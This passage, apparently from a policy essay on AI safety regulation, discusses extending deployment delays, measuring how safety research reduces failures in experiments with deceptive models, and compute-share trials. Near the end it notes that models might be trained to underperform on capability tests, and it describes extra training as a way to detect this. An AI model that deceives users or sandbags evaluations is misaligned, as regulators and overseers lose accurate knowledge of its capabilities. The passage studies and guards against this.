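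Governments could use the same approach for a longer delay by reviewing the evidence at set intervals. They would need to know both how great the danger was and how fast it was falling. If systems failed at the same rate after two years of extra research, another two years of the same work would probably achieve little. Governments could then change the research programme or give up the technology. A rule that extended the delay after every failure might prolong the wait without producing any progress.

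### What people could measure

The exponent b is probably the most useful input to measure, because estimates depend on it even when everything else is known. Researchers could estimate it by studying smaller failures, since they can't count catastrophes. For example, they could give separate teams different amounts of time and computing power to fix the same model after discovering a new way in which AI models deceive their users. Using a newly discovered problem would limit the effect of earlier work on the result.

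If one team had eight times the resources of another, its model should deceive users 41% less often if b is 0.25, 65% less often if b is 0.5, and 88% less often if b is 1. Comparing a moderate number of teams should reveal differences that large. Determining whether methods that prevent small failures also prevent catastrophic ones is harder.

Gan recommends measuring how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. A regulator needs a reliable lower bound for both, rather than an average, because a guarantee has to hold even if the research is disappointing. In the scenario, the regulator could satisfy both limits with evidence that productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value, but not with evidence that it is at least 0.5 times that value.

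Trials of the rules could reduce uncertainty about the other inputs. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies and the government start by requiring 5–20% of computing power for published safety research. Such a trial would show how quickly safety teams can use extra computing power and how much their work also advances capability. Repeated tests of companies' internal models would show how far capability rose while the rules were in force, which is needed to estimate the net delay. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but assessors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the same tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.
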